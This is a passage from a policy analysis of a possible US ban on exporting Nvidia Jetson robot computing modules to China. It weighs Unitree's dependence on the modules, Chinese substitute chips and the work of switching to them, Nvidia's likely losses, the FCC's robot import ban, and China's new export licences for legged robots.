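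Kharon linked other suppliers to Intel depth cameras and to American and European power chips, which control the current to a robot's motors. So Jetson accounts for only part of the 20%, and a ban on Jetson would not affect Unitree's other Western parts.

Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, told Kharon that 20% understates Unitree's reliance on foreign technology, because it misses critical Japanese and German components. According to the prospectus, the figure covers imports through Chinese agents, so it may also leave out foreign chips inside parts that Unitree buys from Chinese factories.

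Unitree's prices suggest that most of its robots have no Jetson. Its cheapest four-legged robot, the Go2 Air, starts at under RMB 10,000, and a Jetson Orin NX at its launch price of $599 (about RMB 4,300) would be more than 40% of that. Unitree sold 23,037 four-legged robots in 2025 at an average of RMB 30,300, and it could hardly have earned a gross margin of 57% if the cheap ones had included such an expensive module. It sells "high-compute modules" separately, in the same product category as robot arms and laser sensors.

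The module is a small expense for humanoids. If all 5,716 humanoids that Unitree built in 2025 had carried an Orin NX at the launch price, the modules would have cost about $3.4 million, or 3% of its material purchases. Unitree could stockpile two years' supply at that rate for about $7 million, roughly 1% of the $610 million it planned to raise from investors. It already built up a stock of electronic components in 2022 to guard against market fluctuations. Unitree gives this as part of the reason such components fell from 40% of its purchases that year to 24% in 2024, according to saranormous (2026), an English translation of the March filing.

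Unitree's dependence on American chips will probably grow because it plans to spend heavily on AI. Through 2025 it put most of its research into bodies and motion control, and it had not yet installed its own general-purpose AI models in its robots at scale. Nearly half the money from its share sale, about RMB 2 billion, is for developing such models. Unitree was also an early adopter of Thor, according to Kharon, and the retailer RoboStore sells a Thor computer that bolts onto the G1's back. A ban imposed now could slow the development of Unitree's next robots, though it would have little effect on those already sold.

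Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, doubts that robots will need ever more powerful chips. In September 2025 he said that high-powered chips such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 were impractical in humanoids and that he expected future robots to use something closer to a phone chip (Caixin Global, 2025). He was speaking at an event held by Qualcomm, which sells phone chips, so he had a reason to please his hosts. But his argument about power and wiring is sound, and Chinese companies know how to design phone chips.

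### The Chinese alternatives

The table compares Chinese chips with three Jetsons. Chinese makers often advertise a single TOPS figure without making clear whether it assumes a sparse model. In those cases the table gives a range from half the advertised figure to the full figure. Prices are for modules unless noted, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions/s) | Memory bandwidth | Manufacturer and process | Price | Use in robots |
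|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin NX | 78 | 102 GB/s | Samsung, 8 nm | $599 | Unitree, AgiBot, Lenovo |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 138 | 205 GB/s | Samsung, 8 nm | $1,599 | UBTech |
| Jetson T5000 (Thor) | 517 | 273 GB/s | TSMC | $2,999 | Unitree's H2 research system |
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | 34–44 GB/s | Samsung, 8 nm | Complete boards from roughly $100 | Motion control in Unitree's G1 |
| D-Robotics S100 | 40–80 | – | TSMC, 7 nm | About $390 as a developer kit | Sold for humanoids and robot arms |
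| Horizon Journey 6P | 280–560 | 205 GB/s | TSMC, 7 nm | – | Mainly cars; D-Robotics offers a robot computer of the same rated speed |
| Huawei Ascend 310P | 140 | 205 GB/s | – | – | Laboratory tests |
| Black Sesame A1000 | 58 | – | TSMC, 16 nm | – | Mainly cars |
| XPeng Turing | 375–750 | – | – | Not sold as a robot module | XPeng's IRON humanoid, three per robot |

Several of these chips began in cars. Like a robot, a driver-assistance computer has to interpret camera images within milliseconds on limited power, so Horizon and Black Sesame already had a product to offer robot makers. The carmaker XPeng uses its Turing chip in both its cars and its humanoid.

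The RK3588 can replace a Jetson only for simple tasks. It has about 20 times the computing power needed to follow a target with the smallest YOLOv8 model. But if a model with 7 billion 4-bit weights generated movements token by token, the RK3588's memory bandwidth would limit it to fewer than two movements a second, compared with about four on the Jetson Orin NX.

Chips in the middle of the table come close to the AGX Orin. The Ascend 310P and the Journey 6P read their memory as fast as the Orin does, so they too can produce at most about eight movements a second with that model. In the test by Zhou, Chen and their colleagues, the Ascend also ran the robot model π0 slightly faster than the AGX Orin did. This is the best evidence that a Chinese chip can do an Orin's job, although Huawei sells the 310P mostly on cards for servers, where it draws up to 72 watts.

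None of the chips that robot makers can readily buy is clearly as good as Thor. The Journey 6P may match Thor's arithmetic speed but has only three quarters of its memory bandwidth. XPeng's Turing may be faster, but XPeng competes with the robot makers that would want it. In the same test by Zhou and Chen's team, Thor ran π0 more than three times as fast as the Ascend. Unitree's prospectus lists real-time computing platforms among the weak points of the industry's supply chain, without naming any supplier.

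A chip supplier's range matters as well as its best product. NVIDIA sells seven Orin modules with the same architecture, so a developer can start on a large module and ship on a small one with few changes to the code. A company that used Rockchip for its cheap robots and Huawei for its expensive ones would have to maintain two versions of its software.

### What switching involves

Most robot programs don't address the chip directly. A developer usually writes a model in PyTorch, a free programming library, which then relies on CUDA, Nvidia's system for running programs on its graphics processors. CUDA programs don't run on Rockchip, Horizon or Huawei chips. Moving a model takes several steps:

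1. **Export.** The developer saves the trained model in a neutral file format that lists its mathematical operations. The weights stay the same, so there is no need to train the model again.
2. **Compile.** The new chip's own software translates those operations into instructions. If the chip doesn't support one of them, an engineer has to rewrite that part of the model or run it on the slower general-purpose processor.
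3. **Lower the precision.** Many robot chips reach their rated speed only with 8-bit numbers. The developer runs sample images through the model to choose suitable ranges for the numbers, then checks how far the outputs have shifted.
4. **Replace the surrounding code.** Programs that read the cameras, resize images and build maps often use Nvidia's libraries too. The new chip needs its own camera drivers and usually a new carrier board.
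5. **Test on the robot.** A model can give nearly the same outputs and still fail if they arrive later or at irregular intervals, because the robot will have moved.

The work of moving a robot's software to a different chip depends heavily on the program. A common object-finding model such as YOLO may take days, since chip makers publish converted versions. A new vision-language-action model is likely to contain operations that the chip's compiler doesn't support. Makers would also have to repeat safety tests for robots that work near people.

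Many developers train robots in Isaac, Nvidia's simulator, where thousands of virtual robots practise at once. A Jetson ban wouldn't take Isaac away from Chinese companies, because it runs on desktop and data-centre processors, not on Jetson. The controller trained there is a small model that can run on almost any chip, and there are free alternatives to Isaac, such as MuJoCo. Chinese companies would urgently need to replace Isaac only if they also lost the desktop cards or Nvidia stopped supporting them.

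Customers, rather than robot makers, would have to do much of the work of moving off Jetson. Unitree controls the G1's motion software and could leave it on the Rockchip chip. The programs on the Jetson belong to the universities and companies that bought the robot, and each would have to convert its own. Unitree has published 43 open-source projects, including tools for simulation and training, and could help by adapting them to a new chip for all its customers. It already tells buyers that it may replace the listed processor module with a more advanced one that performs at least as well.

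There is no known public account of a Chinese robot maker moving a finished product off Jetson that gives the time taken and the performance lost. The closest comparison is with the carmakers NIO and XPeng, which both used Nvidia's Orin for driver assistance. Both announced working chips of their own in mid-2024 and were selling cars with them within a year. But they had already spent years designing the chips, with far more engineers and money than most robot companies have.

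The best guide to how much performance would be lost is the test by Xu, Tan and their colleagues. An AMD processor with nearly Thor's memory bandwidth ran robot models far more slowly than Thor did, partly because the best software exists only for Jetson. A Chinese chip could do better or worse, but the result suggests that substitutes shouldn't be judged by their data sheets. A company with one well-defined task could probably switch from an Orin within months, while a laboratory that tries a new model every few weeks would be held back for years by the loss of Nvidia's software.

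### Who makes the substitutes

Most of the Chinese chips in the table are made in foreign factories. TSMC in Taiwan makes the Horizon and Black Sesame chips, and Samsung makes the RK3588. Both foundries use American equipment, so the US government could cut off many of the Chinese replacements for Jetson as well as Jetson itself.

The foundry rule of January 2025 still lets TSMC and Samsung make a Chinese-designed chip as complex as Orin, which is well under the limit of 30 billion transistors, as long as the foundry or an approved company packages it outside China. The designer can no longer have the chip packaged cheaply at home.

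The transistor limit matters for chips in Thor's class. Horizon says its Journey 6P has 37 billion transistors, which is above the present limit and the slightly higher one for 2027, but below the one that will apply from 2029. NIO's car chip has more than 50 billion. The designer of a chip that size would need approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security or a licence for the shipment. The rule therefore already restricts Chinese designers roughly as much as a cap set between Orin and Thor would restrict Nvidia's customers.

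If the US banned Nvidia from selling the Orin NX to China but left the foundry rule unchanged, a Chinese robot maker could instead buy a D-Robotics module with a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. That would shift business from Nvidia to TSMC. To keep chips of that class from China, the US would also have to lower the transistor limit, which would restrict ordinary Chinese chips for cars, cameras and phones.

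China's leading foundry, SMIC, could then be the fallback. It makes 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei's phones without the most advanced lithography machines, and Orin uses an older 8-nanometre process. Huawei has to rely on SMIC because US rules have kept it from using TSMC since 2020. But chips for phones, cars and data centres already compete for SMIC's production lines.

Robots would need only a small part of that capacity. Suppose a robot chip measures 450 square millimetres, about the size of Orin, and half the chips on each wafer work. A standard wafer has room for about 125 chips, so it yields about 63 good ones, and 100,000 chips would take about 1,600 wafers. Outside estimates put SMIC's output at this level at tens of thousands of wafers a month. 100,000 is a generous figure for demand, because the whole world bought roughly 50,000 humanoids and four-legged robots in 2025, if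 TrendForce's shares are right.

SMIC would still have to give up other chips, since the same 1,600 wafers could produce about 32,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C data-centre processors at the same yield, with two large pieces of silicon in each. Beijing might accept that for robots, but cars would need far more capacity, because 5 million chips of the same size would take nearly 80,000 wafers. SMIC could therefore probably supply Orin-class chips for robots, at a higher cost than TSMC, but not for China's car industry as well without making far fewer AI processors. Matching Thor would be harder still, because an equivalent chip made on an older process would be larger and drain the battery faster.

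Chinese firms struggle to make the high-bandwidth memory that data-centre chips need, but this hardly affects robot chips, which use low-power memory that the Chinese company CXMT already makes. Memory has become expensive everywhere, however, and Unitree names it as the only material whose price rose sharply after 2025.

### Do controls create the rivals?

Opponents of a Jetson ban often point to data-centre chips. Nvidia's share of China's AI server market fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, while Chinese chip makers' share reached 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). By May 2026 Nvidia's forecasts left out all revenue from data-centre processors in China. Jensen Huang said that month that Huawei had had a record year and was "flourishing in our absence", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the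 chips they need’*. He added that Huawei was now exporting its technology to the rest of the world.

Export controls almost certainly caused part of that shift. A Chinese company that could buy only a slowed-down Nvidia chip, and might lose even that, had good reason to try Huawei's. Each large customer that switches finds faults, pays for the next design and adapts its software to the chip, which makes the chip easier for the next customer to adopt. Chinese designers had struggled for years to win such customers while Nvidia's best products were available.

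But market share is a poor measure of how much the controls helped China, because a company can gain share simply when its rival has to leave. Huawei's sales rose partly because buyers had no better option, and those buyers may have less computing power than Nvidia's chips would have given them. A supporter of controls can therefore accept every number in Mills's article and still argue that China is worse off. Huang also has an obvious interest in the argument. If China has all the chips it needs, as he said, renewed American sales would do little to hold back its chip makers.

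Beijing also pushed Nvidia out of the Chinese market. In 2025 Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20. They also reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had designed for China and that US rules allowed, and ordered data centres with state funding to use Chinese processors. When Washington later permitted sales of the H200, Chinese officials held back approvals or made them conditional on purchases of Chinese chips. In these cases, Nvidia didn't regain its customers even though the US allowed the sales.

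The US never stopped Nvidia from selling Orin, its chip for robots and cars, to ordinary Chinese companies. Horizon, Black Sesame, NIO and XPeng still designed rival processors while Orin was freely available, whether to save money, to control their own products or because the state encouraged them. This supports the argument that China pursues substitution whatever Washington does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the bans on data-centre chips from 2022 gave every Chinese buyer of Nvidia products reason to fear that its own supply might be next.

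Open sales of Nvidia's Jetson seem to have slowed the adoption of Chinese substitutes, though perhaps not their development. Chinese alternatives to the Jetson Orin NX have been on sale since at least 2025, but Unitree, AgiBot and Lenovo all chose the Jetson for robots aimed at developers. Beijing has not discouraged use of the Jetson, at least in public, as it did with the H20, and Unitree launched a research robot with Nvidia as recently as June 2026. Customers evidently prefer Nvidia's software, given the choice. A ban would remove that choice and send thousands of developers to D-Robotics, Rockchip and Huawei, which have so far failed to attract them.

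Robot makers would probably switch to Chinese-designed chips faster than data centres did. Chinese firms short of AI processors had to wait for scarce memory and factory capacity, but robot makers need few chips, and TSMC will still make the kind they use for Chinese designers. News of a possible ban may have already started the switch. Unitree says it prefers mature components with a stable supply, and after 30 November a careful purchasing manager would at least test a second supplier.

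How long a ban would delay Chinese robot makers therefore depends on which module it covers. For Orin, a reasonable guess is that a ban would cause one or two years of disruption, mostly for developers, and that Nvidia would permanently lose customers. For Thor, the delay could last longer, because the foundry rule also holds back its Chinese rivals and the software gap is wider. The case for controls is strongest for Thor, although the rule's transistor limit is due to rise in 2027 and again in 2029.

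## What restrictions would cost, and how China could answer

The direct loss of Jetson sales to China would cost Nvidia little. The larger costs would probably fall on American companies that build robots from Chinese parts, if Beijing retaliated, and on buyers uninvolved in the dispute.

### What Nvidia would lose

Nvidia doesn't publish its revenue from Jetson. In the three months to 25 October 2026, it took in $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres and $8.2 billion from a segment it calls Edge Computing (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). That segment isn't mainly about robots, since it also includes PCs, game consoles and workstations. Our World in Data (2026) describes it as one segment covering everything outside data centres. Nvidia introduced it in early 2026 to replace four older categories, including cars.

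The older accounts are slightly more informative. For the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia reported automotive revenue of $592 million under the heading "Automotive and Robotics", but didn't make clear whether the figure included Jetson. That was about a tenth of its $5.8 billion in revenue outside data centres that quarter. If that share hasn't changed, cars and perhaps robots now bring in about $840 million a quarter, or $3.4 billion a year.

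Nvidia doesn't say how much of this comes from China either. In the year to January 2026, customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong accounted for $19.7 billion of its $215.9 billion in revenue, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. That is 9%, down from 19% the year before, and it covers every product. Nvidia also assigns sales by the location of the buyer's headquarters, so Jetsons that a Taiwanese distributor sends to Shenzhen count as sales to Taiwan.

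If half of the $3.4 billion came from China, which is a generous guess, and a ban stopped all of it, Nvidia would lose $1.7 billion a year. It currently takes in that much every day and a half. The loss would be smaller if the rule exempted car computers, but larger if Nvidia used to count Jetson in another category. Legged robots alone are a tiny market, since putting a T5000 in every one sold worldwide in 2025 would have cost about $150 million.

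Nvidia has already written off its much larger sales of data-centre processors to China, so the income it would lose from Jetson controls is a weak argument against them.

Losing developers could eventually cost Nvidia more than losing the module sales, but no public figure supports an estimate. A student who learns Nvidia's software on a cheap Jetson may be more likely to choose Nvidia processors for a data centre later than one who learns Huawei's. Nvidia doesn't break down its 2 million robotics developers by country, so nobody outside the company can tell how many a ban would push towards Chinese chips.

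### The American ban on new foreign robots

The US has already restricted imports of robots. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which names equipment the government considers a security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, advertise or sell them in the US, and equipment on the list can't get it. The FCC (2026) defines the devices as mobile robots, such as humanoids and quadrupeds. Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* also includes autonomous mobile robots, a term that usually means wheeled machines that move goods around warehouses.

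The ban covers only new models. Shops can still import and sell models that the FCC has already authorised, owners can keep using their robots, and federal agencies face no limits on what they buy. Authorised robots can receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*.

The FCC acted on a finding by security agencies convened by the White House. Its public notice quotes two main reasons. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the US economy if supplies stopped, and a networked robot could spy on Americans or let an attacker "remotely commandeer" it. Neither reason concerns the chips that American companies export.

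Makers from allied countries face the same ban. Morrison Foerster calls the rule "country-agnostic on its face but widely understood to target" Chinese technology. A manufacturer can ask the Department of War (the Pentagon) for an exemption. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* warns that applicants must disclose a great deal about their investors, suppliers and factories.

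Chan (2026) reports in *U.S. bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* that China supplies about 85% of the world's humanoids. Kangyuxiao Li, an analyst at Morningstar, told Chan that the U.S. ban on foreign-made humanoids takes away an important future market and protects American developers from cheaper rivals, but "will not materially slow China's overall humanoid development". China's foreign ministry promised "all measures necessary" to defend Chinese companies.

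### China's export licences for robots

On 30 November 2026 China's commerce ministry and customs agency announced that exporters will need licences for certain robots, joints, software and technology from 29 December. Announcement No. 63 covers a robot that walks on legs, or on legs with wheels, if it meets any one of these conditions:

| Feature | Legged robot | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
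| Weight | At least 80 kg with battery and rated load, or 65 kg without battery | Same |
| Working temperature | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | Same |
| Communications | Radio or satellite link | Same |
| Top speed | At least 20 km/h | At least 25 km/h |
| Range | At least 15 km | At least 25 km |
| Jump length | At least 60 cm | At least 100 cm |
| Climbing height | At least 30 cm | At least 80 cm |

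Robots with one or two legs are exempt unless they can join together to form a controlled machine. The table therefore mostly affects large robot dogs, while humanoids can leave China without a licence. The Chinese financial paper STAR Market Daily pointed out that light civilian robots are not covered either.

The control on joints is narrow. A joint here is a unit that combines a motor, gears, a position sensor and electronics. It needs a licence only if it produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque and more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight, and is specially designed for a controlled robot. A joint designed for a humanoid's knee would be exempt no matter how strong it was.

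The controls on software and technology are much broader because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training models. They also cover know-how for arms, dexterous hands, sensors, navigation and groups of robots that work together. Only motion-control technology for basic research is exempt. An American company could import a Chinese humanoid's hand without a licence, but its Chinese supplier would need one to send the design.

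*China to require export licences for big legged robots* (Modern Robotics, 2026), which relied on press reports of the notice, suggests that the controls on components and software could matter more to foreign robot makers than the weight limit. The official text supports this for software but much less for components.

Customs paperwork may delay even exempt goods. An exporter whose product comes close to a threshold has to declare that it isn't controlled and list its specifications, and customs officers can hold the shipment while they check.

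The commerce ministry said that the items have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that it will approve applications that meet the rules. It did not mention Jetson. The announcement appeared about five hours after EconoTimes reported the American proposal, but it is very unlikely to have been a reaction to that report, because the measure needed the State Council's approval and Beijing had already described it to other governments. Chinese officials could have heard about the proposal earlier, but no source shows that they did or that the proposal and the Chinese measure are connected.

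*China will require licences to export advanced legged robots from December* (Stan, 2026) reports that shares in Unitree fell by as much as 9.2% after the announcement. A fall of that size suggests investors expected lost exports or further restrictions, though it is only one day's trading in one company.

The China technology analyst Rui Ma told the Associated Press that Beijing wants to keep sensitive technology from foreign militaries. The Associated Press's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* (2026) attributes the exemption for humanoids to their limited military potential. That is reasonable for today's humanoids, but the Chinese military writers quoted earlier expect much more of future ones. Beijing also has a commercial reason for the exemption, since a licence requirement would disadvantage its leading exporters.

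### How much American robots depend on Chinese parts

Losing Chinese parts would hurt American robot makers more than losing Jetson sales would hurt Nvidia. In 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that the parts for Tesla's Optimus Gen 2 humanoid would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The $85,000 difference would buy 28 Jetson T5000 modules.

The dependence varies from part to part:

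| Part | China's position | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets, which make small motors strong | About 94% of world production, according to the International Energy Agency | Japan; a few new plants in the US and Europe |
| Motors and complete joints | Large volumes at low prices | US, German and Japanese makers, usually at higher prices |
| Reducers, the gears that trade a motor's speed for force | Cheaper models, improving quickly | Japan, which leads in precision |
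| Ball and roller screws | Still partly dependent on imports, as Sobolik found | Europe and Japan |
| Laser distance sensors (lidar) | Largest producers | US, European and Korean makers |

Most of these parts are available from other countries at a higher price. Magnets are the exception, because mines, refineries and magnet factories outside China take years to build. Designers can use motors with weaker magnets or none, but these motors are heavier for the same force, which is a serious handicap in a robot's arm.

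In April 2025, after the US raised tariffs, China began to require export licences for several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk said that month that the licences were affecting Optimus, and that Beijing wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. Ford closed a factory in Chicago for about a week in May because it could not get enough magnets.

At current volumes, replacing Chinese parts would cost little. American companies such as Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm Omdia. At an extra $85,000 per robot, a company that built 500 robots would pay about $43 million more. At 20,000 robots, the extra cost would be $1.7 billion, as much as the generous estimate of Nvidia's loss. But long before reaching that volume, the company would lose most of its customers abroad to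 Chinese rivals, because its robots would cost nearly three times as much to build.

Morgan Stanley's estimate covers one design at one point in time, and prices outside China should fall as suppliers there grow. It also assumes that the other parts are available in large enough quantities. For the first year or two, the effects of a sudden cut-off would be worse than the estimate implies, but they would probably be milder after that.

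### China's options

Announcement No. 63 doesn't cut American companies off from ordinary motors, reducers or humanoid joints. But Beijing could do so just by deleting the words that limit the joint control to heavy robot dogs. It could also slow down magnet licences for robot makers without publishing a new rule.

Beijing could target individual companies instead. In June 2026 it put ten US entities on its export-control list, according to National Business Daily. It could add American robot makers to that list, or tell Chinese companies to stop buying Jetson, as it reportedly did with some of Nvidia's data-centre chips. Stopping those purchases would do China little harm if a US ban had already ended most Jetson sales to China.

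The best precedent for retaliation against an export rule is from autumn 2025. Ten days after BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much wider controls on rare earths. The two governments then agreed to suspend both measures. Beijing had other grievances at the time, but the episode showed that it could get an export rule suspended by retaliating.

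A Jetson ban might provoke a milder response than the subsidiary rule did. That rule affected thousands of companies, while a ban on Thor alone would affect a few hundred at most and leave Chinese alternatives to Orin on sale. Beijing has also called for dialogue on export controls. But it regards robotics as a strategic industry, and it would find it hard to publicly ignore a rule aimed at China's best-known robot companies.

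### Buyers outside the dispute

Restrictions would most directly hurt Chinese civilian users. The same module that could guide a drone also runs weeding machines that distinguish crops from weeds, hospital robots that carry medicines, and teaching kits. Some ways of writing the rules would spare the larger of these buyers.

A ban would affect American universities because many of their laboratories use Unitree's imported Edu robots. Unitree would have to replace the Jetson in these robots, and the FCC might then treat the altered robot as a new model, which it can no longer authorise. Universities could be left unable to buy either version, even though neither agency intended that.

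China's software controls could also hurt the same laboratories. Unitree's free simulation and training tools are the kinds of software that will need a licence. Announcement No. 63 doesn't specify whether posting them online counts as an export.

Hobbyists in America or Europe could still buy a Jetson if the rule applied only to China. But many buy it inside a small computer from a Chinese company such as Seeed Studio, which would lose its supply of modules. Farms and hospitals outside China would be little affected unless their machines came from Chinese factories, but they might have to wait for spare parts if Nvidia had to move module assembly out of China.

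Robot makers in allied countries would have to check whether American parts make up more than 25% of a machine's value, the usual limit. A T5000 at its launch price exceeds that limit in any robot worth less than about $12,000, and an Orin NX does in any worth less than about $2,400. A German company could therefore probably keep selling a $50,000 inspection robot to China, but a Korean company might need a licence to sell a $10,000 delivery robot there. Both would need a licence to send a spare module to a Chinese customer.

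### Whether allies would follow

The US can control Nvidia's modules under its own laws, but it would need allies' help to control robot chips designed by companies such as Renesas in Japan, DeepX in South Korea, MediaTek in Taiwan and NXP in the Netherlands. Without that help, these companies could take some of Nvidia's customers. Washington could try to extend its rules to any chip made with American equipment, but that would force its allies to go along with controls on products that are mostly for civilian use.

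There is no public sign that any of these governments has agreed to match a Jetson rule. They have joined US controls before. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking machines after long negotiations, when a handful of companies dominated the market and the link to advanced chips was plain. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan restricted electronics exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Agreement would be harder to reach on a cheap module with many civilian buyers and several Chinese substitutes.

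Each government also has its own reasons for caution. Samsung and TSMC make robot chips for both Nvidia and its Chinese rivals. European and Japanese manufacturers sell machines to China and need Chinese magnets. China has already targeted Japan with export controls, according to a June 2026 headline in National Business Daily.

The FCC's ban makes it more awkward for Washington to ask allies for matching controls. Conventus Law notes that the ban applies to robots from every foreign country, so allies would be giving up sales in China while the US shuts out their new robots. Washington could offer them exemptions from the ban in return for matching controls, but those exemptions are supposed to depend on whether a robot is safe.

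A ban on Thor might work with only partial support from allies, because few allied companies can match that chip. Partial support would do little for a ban on Orin, because allied and Chinese companies already sell comparable chips.

### Why supporters might accept the cost

Supporters of controls can argue that China may retaliate whatever the US does about Jetson. Beijing announced its robot controls while Jetson was still freely available, and in October it introduced export controls on tunnel-boring machines. If China intends to build its own system of controls, leaving one American product uncontrolled won't stop it. But in autumn 2025 Beijing tied its broadest controls to American actions and suspended them when Washington gave way, which counts against the strongest version of this argument.

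They can also argue that a confrontation would do less damage now than later. American companies make few humanoids today, so a shortage of Chinese parts would halt small production lines rather than a large industry. But young companies are less able than mature manufacturers to survive such a shortage, and a year without affordable joints could put a startup out of business unless the government had first paid for magnet stockpiles and for factories outside China.

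Many who support a ban because they fear Chinese military robots would accept more expensive American robots if the ban delayed Chinese combat robots by even a year or two. At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott said that "profit will never come before patriotism", according to Hendrix. He was talking about advanced AI chips in general, but the principle is easier to apply to Jetson because so little of Nvidia's profit is at stake.

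That argument depends on the ban slowing the military programme, not just the civil industry. Slowing the industry could also slow the programme, because civil sales pay for factories and engineers that an army could later use. But smugglers could supply a weapons laboratory more easily than a robot factory. The delay would therefore affect civil firms first, and the armed forces only later, if they came to rely on those firms' products.
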